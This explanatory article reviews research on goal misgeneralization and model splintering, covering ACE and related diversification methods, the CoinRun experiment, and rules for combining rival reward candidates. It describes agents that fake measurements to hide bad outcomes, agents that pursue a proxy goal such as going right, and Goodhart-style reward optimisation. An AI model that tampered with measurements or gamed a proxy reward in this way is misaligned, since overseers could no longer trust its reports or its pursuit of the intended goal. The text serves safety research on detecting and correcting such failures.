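| DivDis | The heads' answers are independent | Only at one mix rate, which is 50% if each concept's two answers are equally common |
| D-BAT | The heads disagree on every example | Only at a mix rate of 100% |
| ACE | The heads disagree on a chosen minimum number | Whenever each type of disagreement is at least as common as assumed |

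This theorem means that the loss doesn't penalise the right answer, but training still may not find it, since other pairs of heads may also reach zero loss. Daniels and colleagues point out that ordinary training, which doesn't require disagreement, trivially satisfies the same condition.

### What the experiments found

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets in which two features matched perfectly in training. The datasets included the digits stacked with photographs, the birds, pictures of celebrities in which hair colour matched gender, and sentence pairs in which a contradiction always went with a negation word. HappyFaces was not among the six. The team varied the mix rate from 10% to 100% and repeated each test three times.

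The results mostly followed the theory. ACE with a lower bound of 10% beat the other methods when the true mix rate was 10%, but did worse as mismatches grew more common. ACE with a lower bound of 50% did best at mix rates of 50% and above, and poorly below that. DivDis was at its best at 50% and D-BAT at 100%. So ACE's performance still depends on the mix rate, even though a low bound is always valid in theory. ACE uses only a small part of the evidence when the bound is far below the true rate, and a bound above the true rate forces the heads to disagree on examples that aren't mismatches.

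In these comparisons, the researchers used the correct test labels to decide which head to score on which feature. The scores therefore show whether the right concept was on the list, which is the part of the task Armstrong emphasises, but not how much effort it would take to choose it. Two of the researchers worked at Aligned AI, which partly funded the work, so independent tests would be useful.

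On the original Waterbirds images, where 240 of the 4,795 training pictures break the pattern, ACE with the higher bound identified the bird correctly in 92.8% of cases and the background in 90.7%. DivDis was almost as good on birds, at 91.0%, but reached only 72.9% on backgrounds. A background classifier is useless to someone who only wants to identify birds, but it matters if one doesn't yet know which concept the labels were for.

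On the worst combination of bird and background, ACE scored 70.9% and DivDis 67.7%. Lee and colleagues had reported 81.0% for DivDis on the same images, or 85.6% with more information for tuning it. The two tests of DivDis differ by at least 13.3 points, while ACE and DivDis differ by only 3.2, so I would not read much into small differences here.

The original task is a different kind of problem because a method can find those 240 exceptions and give them more weight. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) found them by slightly altering the training images after training. The network had learned a shared rule for typical images but fitted the exceptions one by one, so its answers on the exceptions changed far more often. Rebalancing the data accordingly raised a single classifier's accuracy on the worst combination from 57.3% to 80.8%. This repair can't work when the correlation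 is complete, because there are no exceptions to find.

### Choosing the settings without the answers

All these methods have settings, such as how heavily to weight disagreement. Developers usually try several values and keep the one that scores best on labelled examples. This is misleading when the features are completely correlated in those examples, because a head that has learned the wrong feature still scores perfectly. Daniels and colleagues found that better scores on held-out labelled data went with worse results for ACE on the new data.

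They used ACE's total loss instead, measured on held-out examples from both the labelled and unlabelled sets, and found that it tracked accuracy on the new data almost perfectly. They also used this loss to help estimate the mix rate, by running ACE with a range of lower bounds and looking for the point where the loss got clearly worse, which suggests that no genuine disagreements between the heads are left. This worked very well on artificial images and moderately well on realistic ones. However, they used the true answers to help pick the cut-off for "clearly worse", and they describe that cut-off as ad hoc.

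### Faked measurements

Another experiment in the same paper is closer to Armstrong's concern about wireheading. A model learns to predict several measurements of what an agent has done. In trusted cases the measurements are always accurate, but in harder, untrusted cases the agent may fake them to hide a bad outcome. The task is to tell real successes from faked ones. "The outcome was good" and "the measurements look good" fit the trusted cases equally well, just as clean air and clean sensor readings did for the AI that was meant to reduce emissions.

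Here ACE can identify the right head without asking anyone. The agent never fakes a bad result, so the heads should disagree only when the measurements are good but the outcome is bad. The intended head is the one that classifies those cases as bad.

Daniels and colleagues used two small language models, with about 350 million and 1 billion parameters. They scored each method by how reliably its detector ranked a real success above a faked one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best existing method scored 0.985 on one dataset and 0.961 on the other. ACE came within 0.01 of that method on the first dataset. On the second, it did better than DivDis and the simple baselines but worse than the best existing method.

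The best method learns from untrusted cases in which the measurements contradict one another, which suggests that the agent tampered with only some of them. ACE ignored the untrusted measurements, so it might still work against an agent skilled enough to leave no contradictions, though the experiment didn't test this. About 10% of the apparent successes in the untrusted data were fake, which also suited the lower bound of 10%.

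### Is this just clustering?

Holtman objected that HappyFaces no longer looked like a test of behaviour outside the training distribution. He thought it resembled clustering, the task of sorting unlabelled data into groups. A simple solution he described would sort the unlabelled faces into four clusters, use the labelled faces to identify the two familiar clusters, and then assign the other two to "happy" and "sad" in both possible ways, producing both classifiers. He didn't expect it to win, because the first step ignores the labels, which a more specialised clustering algorithm could use.

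Aligned AI replied that the benchmark was a toy model of automatically detecting and correcting splintering while engineers monitor a system in use. In that setting, unlabelled data would arrive naturally, and the tool would assist people who know the subject. Holtman accepted this as a good way to frame the benchmark.

The reply justifies the set-up but doesn't refute the comparison, and the design of ACE supports Holtman's reading. ACE trains on confident disagreements, which pushes the boundary between answers into regions with few examples. Daniels and colleagues expect this to help because they assume human concepts also have their boundaries there, with examples bunched on either side. That is plausible for smiles and printed words, but less so for happiness, where the difficult cases may lie along a continuum or be too rare to form a cluster.

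The comparison with clustering also shows a limit of the results. ACE trains on unlabelled examples from the new setting, so its good results apply to settings from which someone has already collected data. It gets no evidence about a fifth combination that appears only later.

### More candidates and other ways to find them

The second basic limitation that Daniels and colleagues name, after the choice of lower bound, is that heads can learn to disagree about something irrelevant. If the unlabelled faces also differ in lighting, for example, one head might change its answer in dim pictures while still fitting every label. This disagreement would still lower the loss.

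Adding more heads is difficult. If each head has two possible answers, two heads can disagree in two ways, but ten can disagree in 1,022, and ACE's basic version needs examples of every one. All the ACE experiments used two heads. With four heads, DivDis found more features in the four-part collages than with two, but it scored only 53.4% on the photographs. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* reports that, in practice, adding hypotheses doesn't solve these methods' main problems. The best learning algorithm depends on the unlabelled data, and using the second-best one lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points on standard tests.

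Other researchers look for candidates in different ways. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, aim to train diverse ensembles at a larger scale, because making models disagree on separate samples takes a lot of computation. *DIVERSE* (2026) searches for disagreement within a "Rashomon set", the collection of models that perform about equally well on a task.

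*UNMASK* (2026) gives a language model batches of training texts without their labels and asks for surface patterns that recur but aren't logically necessary for the task. The model describes each pattern in words and writes a short expression that a computer can evaluate as true or false on any text. A person can then read the candidate directly instead of inferring it from the examples on which two heads disagree. This suits patterns such as a recurring word or a typical sentence structure. Writing such an expression for "this person is happy" would be much harder, so for the concepts that matter most to Armstrong, the candidates will probably have to come from what a model has learned about the world.

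## The CoinRun experiment

Unlike an image classifier, an agent has to act, and its training may already have built its behaviour around the wrong one of several candidate concepts. In September 2023, Armstrong and colleagues at Aligned AI published a test of whether ACE could help such an agent. They used the video game CoinRun, the source of the standard example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead.

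### The game

Each CoinRun level is a new, computer-generated obstacle course. The agent starts on the left and has to get past monsters and lava to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. The level ends when the agent touches the coin, dies or runs out of time.

In the original game, used for training, the coin always lies next to the wall at the right-hand end. An agent therefore reaches the coin whether it pursues the coin or only tries to get to the right-hand end. Either way, it gets 10 points if it survives and nothing if it doesn't, so the rewards can't show which goal is intended. Varying the monsters and platforms makes the agent a better player, since it can't memorise a route, but provides no evidence about the goal. For the test levels, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random place that the agent can reach.

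The training rewards fit at least three goals: getting the coin, touching the end wall and continuing to move right. The agent in the original study had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward to expect from each situation. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, with no discernible difference between levels where a coin was visible and levels where it wasn't. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there, even though this took it away from the spot where the critic's estimates were highest. The two parts had learned different wrong goals, moving right for the actor and touching the wall for the critic.

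### How the ACE agent got its goal

Armstrong and colleagues' procedure had four steps:

1. They trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always at the right-hand end.
2. The ACE agent explored 50 test levels, where the coin was in random places. It got no rewards there.
3. ACE used these levels to reinterpret the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for going right.
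4. A person chose between the two candidates, or the agent pursued both.

The person chose between the candidates by looking at two images, each showing a situation that one candidate rated highly, and picking the one that deserved a high reward. This choice provided one bit of information. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen reward. In the results, "the ACE agent" means this version.

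The other version, the "prudent" agent, got no answer and maximised the average of the two rewards, which is one of several rules for acting on rival goals. If touching the coin ends the level, as in the original game, this is harder. To earn both rewards in full, the agent has to reach the right-hand end first and then come back for the coin, with more chances to die on the way.

### The results

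The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. As a baseline, they used a policy that alternates at random between moving right and jumping right.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Go-right policy | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE agent | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

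The go-right policy gets more than half of the coins because they are often in its path. Aligned AI reported that the ACE agent more than quadrupled the standard agent's performance relative to this baseline. This is correct, since the ACE agent beat the baseline by 16.20 percentage points and the standard agent beat it by 3.63, a ratio of about 4.5. The improvement is smaller when the baseline isn't subtracted. The ACE agent got about a fifth more coins than the standard agent, and the share of coins missed fell from 40.87% to 28.30%.

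The four-fold figure is also sensitive to the baseline, because the standard agent scored only slightly above it. The ratio would have been 2.4 if the baseline had scored 50%, and 12 if it had scored 58%. The choice of baseline was also open to question. Langosco and colleagues had used a different one, the rate at which an agent that couldn't see the coin would run into it by accident. Such an agent still plays well, whereas a policy that jumps at random probably dies more often. Armstrong thought that the standard agent's small lead probably came from avoiding monsters and lava. If so, the lead is weak evidence that the agent was pursuing the coin, and a ratio based on it isn't very meaningful.

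The 12.57-point difference between the ACE agent and the standard agent is the better figure to quote because it doesn't depend on a baseline. With 50,000 levels, a gap that large can't be due to chance in which levels came up, but the number of levels doesn't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

Aligned AI also published recordings that make the difference in goals easier to see. In one level, both agents jump over the coin. The ACE agent then jumps back to get it, while the standard agent ends up jumping up and down against the right-hand wall. In another level, the coin is on a ledge with monsters behind it. The ACE agent goes straight to the coin. The standard agent would have to get past the monsters to reach the right-hand end, and it stays on the left. Someone who watched only the second recording might conclude that the standard agent was a worse player.

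### Did it solve the problem?

The experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation": an agent in this game can learn to pursue the intended goal much more often after it explores some new levels without rewards and a person answers one question. This is still a substantial result, because the rewards could never have favoured the coin.

The test was easy in one important way, because two hypotheses were enough. The 50 new levels moved the coin but left everything else at the right-hand end in place, so "touch the wall" and "keep going right" were still equivalent. If the walls had been permeable, those two goals would have differed and there would have been at least three hypotheses, which one bit of information can't always distinguish. An agent in a richer world would face many more hypotheses.

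Outsiders also couldn't check how ACE had found the two hypotheses, since Aligned AI hadn't published the algorithm. Readers of the announcement asked what ACE was, and how such a method could work without much prior training or specialist knowledge. A designer who builds in the idea that coins are important has already solved most of the problem. The company's 2025 paper on selective disagreement partly answered the question by explaining ACE for classifiers.

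The comparison between the agents also isn't quite equal, because Langosco and colleagues' agents never saw the test conditions before the test, whereas the ACE agent explored them and then trained further. A control agent given the same extra training with the "go right" reward would show how much of the gain came from the new goal. But the extra training lasted only 100,000 steps, a two-thousandth of the original training, so extra practice at the game probably explains little of the gain.

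The ACE agent missed almost three in every ten coins. Some of these misses may be failures of skill rather than signs of the wrong goal, because an agent can head for the coin and die on the way. Langosco and colleagues measured the two kinds of failure separately, counting how often an agent died or got stuck in the familiar levels and how often it passed the coin and reached the end in the new ones. An overall coin rate combines the two, so it can't show how often the ACE agent still had the wrong goal.

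Armstrong responded to the worry about generality by saying that ACE needs no human input beyond the one bit and works with different types of model and data, including images, text and tables. As evidence, he described a classifier trained on smiling faces with a red bar beneath them and frowning faces with a blue bar. The bars are much simpler to learn than the expressions, but ACE separated the two. He added that Aligned AI had ways of choosing the reward without human feedback, but left them for a later post. He also thought it plausible that methods for generalising goals in small problems would extend to more dangerous ones. The paper calls the result a first step, which is much more defensible than its subtitle.

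Press coverage was less cautious. Kahn (2023) reported the result as 72% against 59% in the *Fortune* article *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough*. He wrote that ACE forms two hypotheses, tests which one better accounts for the new data, and repeats this until it finds an objective that fits. In the published experiment, however, a person chose between the hypotheses. The new levels contained no rewards, so they couldn't show which goal the designers meant.

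Kahn's main example was the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 as she crossed the road away from a crosswalk. According to Kahn, the car's training data showed pedestrians only in crosswalks, so its software had learned to identify crosswalks. A car can't safely go through 50 such encounters before it learns what a pedestrian is. Armstrong told Kahn that he saw good progress with half as many examples, and that the company wanted the system to find the right objective the first time it encountered unfamiliar data. Kahn noted that the Uber car would have needed to do this to avoid the crash.

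### Remedies that use rewards

The coin example is still a standard illustration, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to explain goal misgeneralization. But most later experiments use mazes and other small grid games.

The simplest remedy, which predates ACE, is to move the coin in some of the training levels. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent generalised far better when just 2% of the levels had randomly placed coins. In a training set of 100,000 levels, that would be 2,000 levels in which the agent gets a reward for reaching the coin and none for reaching the right-hand end. A designer who knows that the coin might move should do this. ACE is meant for designers who find out later, or who can't supply rewards in the new conditions.

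Training doesn't always teach the intended goal when 2% of levels distinguish it from a proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied this share from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In their game with a mouse and cheese, ordinary training produced mice that headed for the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. A game about collecting keys to open chests also needed about 10%, but about 1% was enough in a game where the cheese usually lay on a dish.

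They compared this with the training they recommend, which concentrates on the levels where the score falls furthest short of the best possible. One version stores and replays these levels, and another also edits them slightly to produce similar ones. If the mouse ignores the cheese, it falls far short on the few levels with cheese outside the corner, so those levels soon make up much more of the training. In the corner game, every version of this method worked when only 1% of the levels distinguished the goals. The strongest version worked in all three games at every nonzero percentage they tested.

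That version relied on a program that calculated the best possible score for each level, which designers of more complicated systems won't usually have. When the method had to estimate the best score from the agent's own attempts, the version with edits did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. High scores were hard to reach by chance in the levels that mattered, so the method underestimated how badly the agent was doing there. When no training level separated the goals, as in CoinRun, the method had no such levels to concentrate on. It could still succeed if its edits could move the cheese out of the corner, but then it also needed the correct reward in the levels it created.

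### Replacing the missing reward

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried to do without that reward. They paused a maze agent's training two-thirds of the way through and gave samples of its behaviour to the language model GPT-4 Turbo. In 80% of their queries, GPT-4 Turbo identified that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable in training. The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, used the language model to compare pairs of the agent's attempts, and built a new reward from 1,800 comparisons. The agent finished its training in the original mazes with this reward.

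This resembles ACE in using unrewarded new levels to expose the ambiguity, but the prompt told the language model that the mouse was supposed to reach the cheese, which replaced the one bit of information a human supplied in ACE. The language model only had to recognise success, which was much easier than achieving it. It was right 77% of the time about whether a path reached the cheese but could solve only 10% of the mazes itself.

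The new reward improved generalisation for seven of the ten sizes of the region where the cheese could appear during training. It made no difference when the cheese was always in the same place, because the agent then went back to mazes where the same path served both goals, and there were no mistakes for even a perfect reward to correct. The comparison suggests that ACE's exploration of new levels mattered as much as its choice of reward.

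An agent may also lack the features that the right goal requires. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) found signs that a standard CoinRun agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. If that holds generally, a method that only reinterprets what such an agent has learned can't recover the goal "get the coin". The missing feature would have to come from elsewhere, such as the images of the new levels.

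Some researchers have recently tried to detect wrong goals before an agent meets new conditions. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains agents whose policies are decision trees, which people can read as a series of simple tests. In a grid game where the goal and the lava never moved during training, people could see from the tree that the agent hadn't learned the general task, and the agent got stuck when the goal and lava moved. This is only weak evidence that the method would have detected the CoinRun agent's wrong goal, because getting stuck is closer to a failure of skill than to the competent pursuit of a wrong goal.

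Brown and Young found that unintended goals can be quite orderly. They gave every object a score for each of 108 maze agents, and in about 90% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Agents trained on one object and then on another kept some of their attraction to the first object's features, even when the second object didn't share them.

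This could explain some of the coins the ACE agent missed, since it had learned to go right over 200 million steps before training for 100,000 steps on the new reward. One could test this by training it longer on the new reward and checking whether it still ran past coins it could have reached safely.

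## Acting when the candidate concepts disagree

An AI may have to act before anyone tells it which of its candidate rewards is right. In the CoinRun experiment, the prudent agent maximised the average of its two candidates and got the coin in 65.42% of levels. Other rules are possible, and the choice matters most when a high score on one candidate means a low score on another.

### Four rules for combining rewards

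Suppose the AI gives candidate $i$ a probability $p_i$, and an option scores $x_i$ on that candidate. The AI could choose the option that maximises any of these:

$$\text{Average:}\quad \sum_i p_i x_i \qquad\qquad \text{Minimum:}\quad \min_i x_i$$

$$\text{Soft minimum:}\quad -\frac{1}{k}\ln\sum_i p_i e^{-k x_i} \qquad\qquad \text{Sum of logarithms:}\quad \sum_i \ln(1+x_i)$$

The average lets a gain on one candidate make up for an equal loss on another that is equally likely. The other three are conservative combinations, designed to avoid serving any candidate badly. The minimum depends only on the lowest score, not on the probabilities, so a candidate with a probability of 1% counts as much as one with 99%. The soft minimum is close to the average when $k$ is small and close to the minimum when $k$ is large. The logarithms give diminishing returns, so raising a score from 0 to 4 adds 1.61,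 while raising it from 4 to 10 adds only 0.79.

In *Inverse Reward Design*, a method Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the AI treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants in the training environment. It considers every reward that could have led the designer to write the same thing, and in a new environment it maximises the lowest value that any of them gives. For example, a designer who wrote a reward for crossing grass and dirt might never have thought about lava. Some of the candidate rewards then penalise lava heavily, so the robot goes around it. Armstrong described his own approach in 2020 as almost the same, but he puts the uncertainty in the features the reward depends on.

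This example applies the rules to three options and two equally likely candidates. Option A scores 10 on the first candidate and 0 on the second, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 4 on both.

| Rule | A (10, 0) | B (0, 10) | C (4, 4) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5 | 5 | 4 | A or B |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 4 | C |
| Soft minimum, $k=0.1$ | 3.80 | 3.80 | 4.00 | C |
| Sum of logarithms | 2.40 | 2.40 | 3.22 | C |

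The soft minimum picks C only if $k$ is above about 0.08. With a smaller $k$, it agrees with the average.

### The problem of scale

The numbers in a reward function have no natural unit. Measuring the second candidate in different units could make every score on it ten times as high, or a tenth as high, without changing the options.

| Rule | Original | Second candidate × 10 | Second candidate ÷ 10 |
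|---|---|---|---|
| Average | A or B | B | A |
| Minimum | C | C | C |
| Soft minimum, $k=0.1$ | C | C | A |
| Sum of logarithms | C | C | A |

Changing the units of one candidate's scores can also change which option has the highest minimum. This doesn't happen with A, B and C because A and B each score zero on one of the candidates, and zero stays zero in any unit. If a fourth option scores 6 on the first candidate and 3 on the second, C still has the higher minimum, by 4 to 3. But if the second candidate's scores are doubled, the new option scores 6 on both and beats C.

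Using $\ln x$ instead of $\ln(1+x)$ would remove the dependence on units, because a change of unit would add the same constant to every option's score. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a zero on any candidate, however improbable, would rule an option out. The choice would also depend heavily on where someone had set the zero point.

In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong asks designers to normalise the candidates, or put them on a common scale, before combining them. Otherwise an AI that maximises the average will put most of its effort into whichever candidates are easiest to score highly on. For example, raising a variable labelled "humans have flourishing lives" is probably easier than giving people flourishing lives. Armstrong says normalising removes this problem, though every standard method introduces a small distortion of its own.

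A commenter on the post pointed out that rescaling a reward has the same effect on the average as changing its probability, so choosing the scale also means choosing the weights. For example, multiplying the second candidate reward by ten is equivalent to moving the probabilities from 50% each to about 9% and 91%.

### Is averaging too reckless?

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The usual fear about averaging is a version of this law, in which the AI finds an extreme option that does well on the average but terribly on what people want. *When Goodharting is optimal* argues that the extreme option is sometimes correct.

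Its example is a robot in a row of three squares. The robot gives a probability of 50.1% to a reward of one point for each turn it spends on the left square, and 49.9% to the same reward for the right square. To maximize the average of the two, it should go left and stay there forever. Someone who cared only about the right square, but didn't yet know which candidate would turn out more probable, would still prefer maximizing the average to having the robot walk back and forth, because walking wastes turns in the middle. This is true even though staying on the left seems unfair to the other candidate when the probabilities are so close.

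Armstrong concludes that when people object to such behaviour, they usually know something about their values that the rewards leave out, often that returns diminish. If the robot's next turn on a square is worth only $1/(\ln n+1)$ after $n$ turns there, the best policy keeps returning to both squares, even if one candidate is much more probable than the other. Armstrong thinks human values work this way, since a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. He told AXRP that most people have no settled view of how many human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but that most of the answers they might give don't lead to a world without art or a world without people.

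The options available also matter. When a good compromise exists, simple averaging will often lead to it. In the worked example, averaging never selects C, whatever the probabilities. If C scored 6 on both candidates, averaging would select it whenever each candidate's probability was between 40% and 60%.

Abram Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* argues that none of this guarantees much. Demski asks why optimising a mixture of slightly wrong rewards would be safe if optimising one of them is dangerous. A candidate's probability sets the rate at which the AI trades it against the others, but doesn't reserve it any share of the resources. A candidate therefore needs a probability above one half to be sure of any consideration.

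For example, suppose three candidates have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. An option that scores 0, 10 and 10 has an expected score of 6, so it beats an option that scores 5 on all three, even though it scores 0 on the most probable candidate. Demski makes a similar point in the comments with an AI that is unsure whether to make paperclips or staples. It won't make half of each. It may look for an object that serves as both, but if that object takes more material, the AI will make only paperclips or only staples, despite the risk of choosing wrong.

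Armstrong replied that this holds only if the true reward is roughly linear in resources. If losing a key ingredient would sharply reduce the reward, maximising the average protects that ingredient. In the example with three candidates, the sum of logarithms is highest for the option that scores 5 on each. Demski also suggested that the worst case may be unlikely, because all the candidates generalise from the same data and should overlap a good deal, though he didn't think the overlap was quite enough on its own. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth also examines when maximising a simplified measure does harm, and suggests that the harmful cases are a problem for any application of decision theory.

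### Is the minimum too cautious?

The minimum avoids these gambles, but Armstrong argues in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021) that using it can lose an unlimited amount of value. He imagines an AI with a list of things that might each be essential to a good world, such as the existence of conscious minds. Losing an essential item makes the world's other goods worthless. The AI knows how many items on the list are essential, but not which.

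If only one of a trillion trillion items is essential, giving up any particular item carries a minute risk. Averaging over the candidates gives that risk a correspondingly small weight, while taking the minimum counts the loss as certain and total. If one of the items is already missing, an AI maximizing the minimum would sacrifice nearly all the other value in the world for an infinitesimal chance of restoring it.

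Armstrong mainly argues that any good reason for using the minimum can be used to improve the average instead. Suppose the designer prefers C in the worked example because a score of zero on the right candidate would be catastrophic. Then the zeros should be large negative numbers. If each zero becomes −20, A and B average −5, and maximizing the average also selects C. Unlike the minimum, the average also lets the designer specify how large a gain would justify a small risk of catastrophe.

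A reader of *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* objected that this fails when the unknowns come from an opponent. Someone driving through a minefield shouldn't assume the mines are scattered at random, because the enemy will have put them where they do the most harm. The driver has to plan for the worst likely arrangement, which is much closer to using the minimum.

Usually nobody chooses an AI's candidate rewards to trick it, so Armstrong has the better argument when the designers know roughly how bad each kind of failure would be, though often they won't. He concedes that people may misjudge these trade-offs so badly that the cruder rule is safer in practice, but he thinks the average would probably still do better.

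### When to be cautious

A rule for combining rewards also needs to be cautious at the right times. Two older designs control caution with a number set in advance. A quantilizer takes the actions a person might plausibly choose, ranks them by expected reward, and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. If $q$ is 0.1, the quantilizer is at most ten times as likely as the person to take any given action. A disastrous mistake that people make once in a million attempts would then happen at most once in 100,000.

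The other design is a pessimistic agent, which assumes the worst among the possibilities it takes seriously. michaelcohen, who worked on it with Marcus Hutter, describes it as reluctant to make unprecedented things happen. A number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic it is. With a higher $\beta$, the agent needs more observations before it starts to act and is less likely to do better than a human.

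Armstrong objects that neither $q$ nor $\beta$ gives any guidance on how much caution is appropriate. A quantilizer in the factory would use the same $q$ for a tray of ordinary rubes as for a tray of vanadium ones. Armstrong wants the AI to act normally while its candidates agree, become conservative when its reward splinters, and very conservative when it splinters a lot.

The complaint is stronger against quantilizers than against the pessimistic agent, whose caution varies with the situation. But the pessimistic agent responds to novelty rather than ambiguity, so it might hesitate over a repainted car. Armstrong's proposal doesn't eliminate tuning either, since somebody still has to set the threshold for splintering and, with a soft minimum, choose $k$. These settings at least apply to something that changes from case to case.

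He also suggested in 2020 that some broad preferences, such as "avoid slavery", should start as loose requirements and become stricter as the world moves further from the training environment. The AI would increasingly have to respect a soft minimum of all the natural ways to extend the concept, so that in a strange enough future it would be wary of anything resembling slavery.

An AI that knows when to be cautious still has to decide what to do. Steven Byrnes's *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* considers an AI with a circuit that detects confusion. The circuit could flag model splintering, but it could also flag a harmless misunderstanding about proteins, and Byrnes isn't sure what should happen once it detects confusion. He suggests watching only for confusion about a few safety-critical concepts, such as the AI's own programming or corrections from its supervisor.

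### Keeping the background as it was

Combining candidates protects only what the candidates include. If "happy and human" isn't among them, the AI might replace people with cheerful robots. Armstrong's safeguard, the score $\log Q(e)$ for how probable a situation was in training, forms part of what he calls a feature-preserving reward. With $R$ as the training reward, one version is

$$R'(e)=\big(\max R-R(e)\big)\cdot\log Q(e)$$

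The first factor is how far the situation's reward falls below the best reward in training. The second is never positive, and is more negative for rarer situations. If the best reward is 10, a situation with a reward of 6 and a probability of 0.1 gets $4\times(-2.3)$, or −9.2. A situation with the same reward but a probability of 0.01 gets −18.4.

Taken literally, this version gives zero to every situation with the best reward, however strange it is. Adding a multiple of $\log Q(e)$ to the ordinary reward would fix this. Armstrong presented the formula as one option among many, but they all share a larger problem, which is that $Q$ measures how unusual something is, not how much it matters.

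He illustrates this with a self-driving taxi that learns from recorded trips to the airport, perhaps ranked by speed. On every trip, the passengers arrived alive, with their luggage and with no police car in pursuit. An AI that preserves these features won't simply drive as fast as it can. But the taxi was also yellow on every trip. Neither a dead passenger nor a blue taxi appears in the data, so the AI has no reason to avoid one more than the other. It may not even have a feature for whether the passenger survived.

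If the penalty is strong, the taxi can hardly improve on the human drivers, because driving much faster than they did is also unusual. If the designers weaken the penalty, they weaken it equally for survival and paint.

Armstrong's remedy is to let chosen features vary without penalty. The designers would let the taxi's speed go beyond its range in training, while still requiring no accidents or speeding tickets. They would also check that the AI's features give priority to survival, and have it warn them if a later change in its model undermined that priority.

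The same approach might help an AI that learns to treat cancer from records of successful cases. Those patients lived longer, but they also complained of pain and paid more taxes. An AI surgeon that preserved every feature of those cases might hurt its patients to keep their pain after surgery at the usual level. The designers could let pain vary, leaving the AI free to reduce it. They could also add examples, such as robots labelled as failures, so that the training reward itself accounts for the difference.

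Armstrong warns that every extra freedom adds ways for things to go wrong. The designers also have to think of a feature before they can exempt it. Exempting speed is easy, but a powerful AI could change many things that nobody thought to list as either fixed or free.

Armstrong's *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so* outlines a project in which the AI would learn for itself some of what it should preserve. The project starts from two small test environments in the style of Victoria Krakovna's research on side effects. In one, a sushi roll travels along a conveyor belt towards a person who wants to eat it, and the agent shouldn't knock it off on the way to its goal. In the other, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt. The agent should rescue it, and shouldn't put it back on the belt afterwards just to restore the original course of events.

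A formula that penalises any departure from a baseline has trouble with both the sushi and the vase, because they differ in what they mean to people. Armstrong proposed putting the agent in a simulated world where the "humans" are already getting on reasonably well. They usually eat the sushi they order and rarely put precious vases on dangerous belts, so the agent could learn what is acceptable from what typically happens. He expected the first version to be far too conservative, and would then relax it while keeping as much of the good behaviour as possible. The plan doesn't include a method for relaxing the caution selectively, which was also the difficult part of the taxi example.

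### Filan's blockchain objection

Conservative combination works best when the candidates have something in common. On AXRP, Daniel Filan also used his example of the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions that gets longer almost every day, to argue that they may have nothing in common:

1. The world always contains some feature with a value it has never had before, such as the length of the blockchain.
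2. Filan's wish for a high bank balance so far fits both "always high" and "high until the blockchain reaches a certain length, then low".
3. Once the blockchain reaches that length, the second candidate is the first with its sign reversed. Any change that is good on one is equally bad on the other.
4. A conservative combination needs options that are tolerable on both candidates, and no change to the balance is good on both.
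5. The method therefore fails unless something keeps such candidates out.

Let $x$ be the change in the balance. One candidate scores it $x$ and the other $-x$. If they are equally likely, the average is always zero, so the AI has no preference. The minimum is $-|x|$, which is highest when $x$ is zero, so the AI would try to keep the balance unchanged. The sum of logarithms, $\ln(1-x^2)$, also peaks at zero. One could build the same pair of candidates for any value, including human life.

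One of Armstrong's replies was that a reversal makes a goal more complex, since a goal with a switch in it takes longer to state. If this reduced the reversed candidate's probability to 10%, the average would be $0.9x-0.1x$, or $0.8x$, and the AI would go on trying to raise the balance. But the minimum ignores probabilities, so it would still be $-|x|$. An AI using such a rule has to exclude the reversed candidate altogether. Armstrong said he didn't want to rely too much on complexity.

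He also argued that odd candidates tend to cancel out, because for every candidate under which Filan wants the opposite, there is another under which he cares twice as much. Those two don't cancel exactly, since $-x$ and $2x$ average $x/2$, but the average still has the same sign as $x$. When Filan pressed him, Armstrong instead paired "you stop valuing human life" with "you value it twice as much", which average out to the original value.

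Filan agreed that such candidates were equally unlikely, but asked how the AI would know this. An example from Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* shows why it matters. A factory owner wants nails, but the AI's measure is the number of straight pieces of metal. If $N$ is the number of nails and $P$ the number of pieces, the mirror image of the owner's goal is $2P-N$. The average of $N$ and $2P-N$ is $P$, so an AI that thought the two goals equally likely would be right to fill the world with straight pieces of metal. Nobody wants $2P-N$, but the AI has to know that before it decides which candidates should cancel.

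Armstrong's remaining replies use that kind of knowledge. One is that nothing in Filan's behaviour suggests a reversal. Another is that people have meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. If asked, most would say they don't want their values to reverse when the blockchain reaches a certain length. Armstrong acknowledged that nobody can derive values from observations alone, so the AI would also need assumptions about how people's statements relate to their values.

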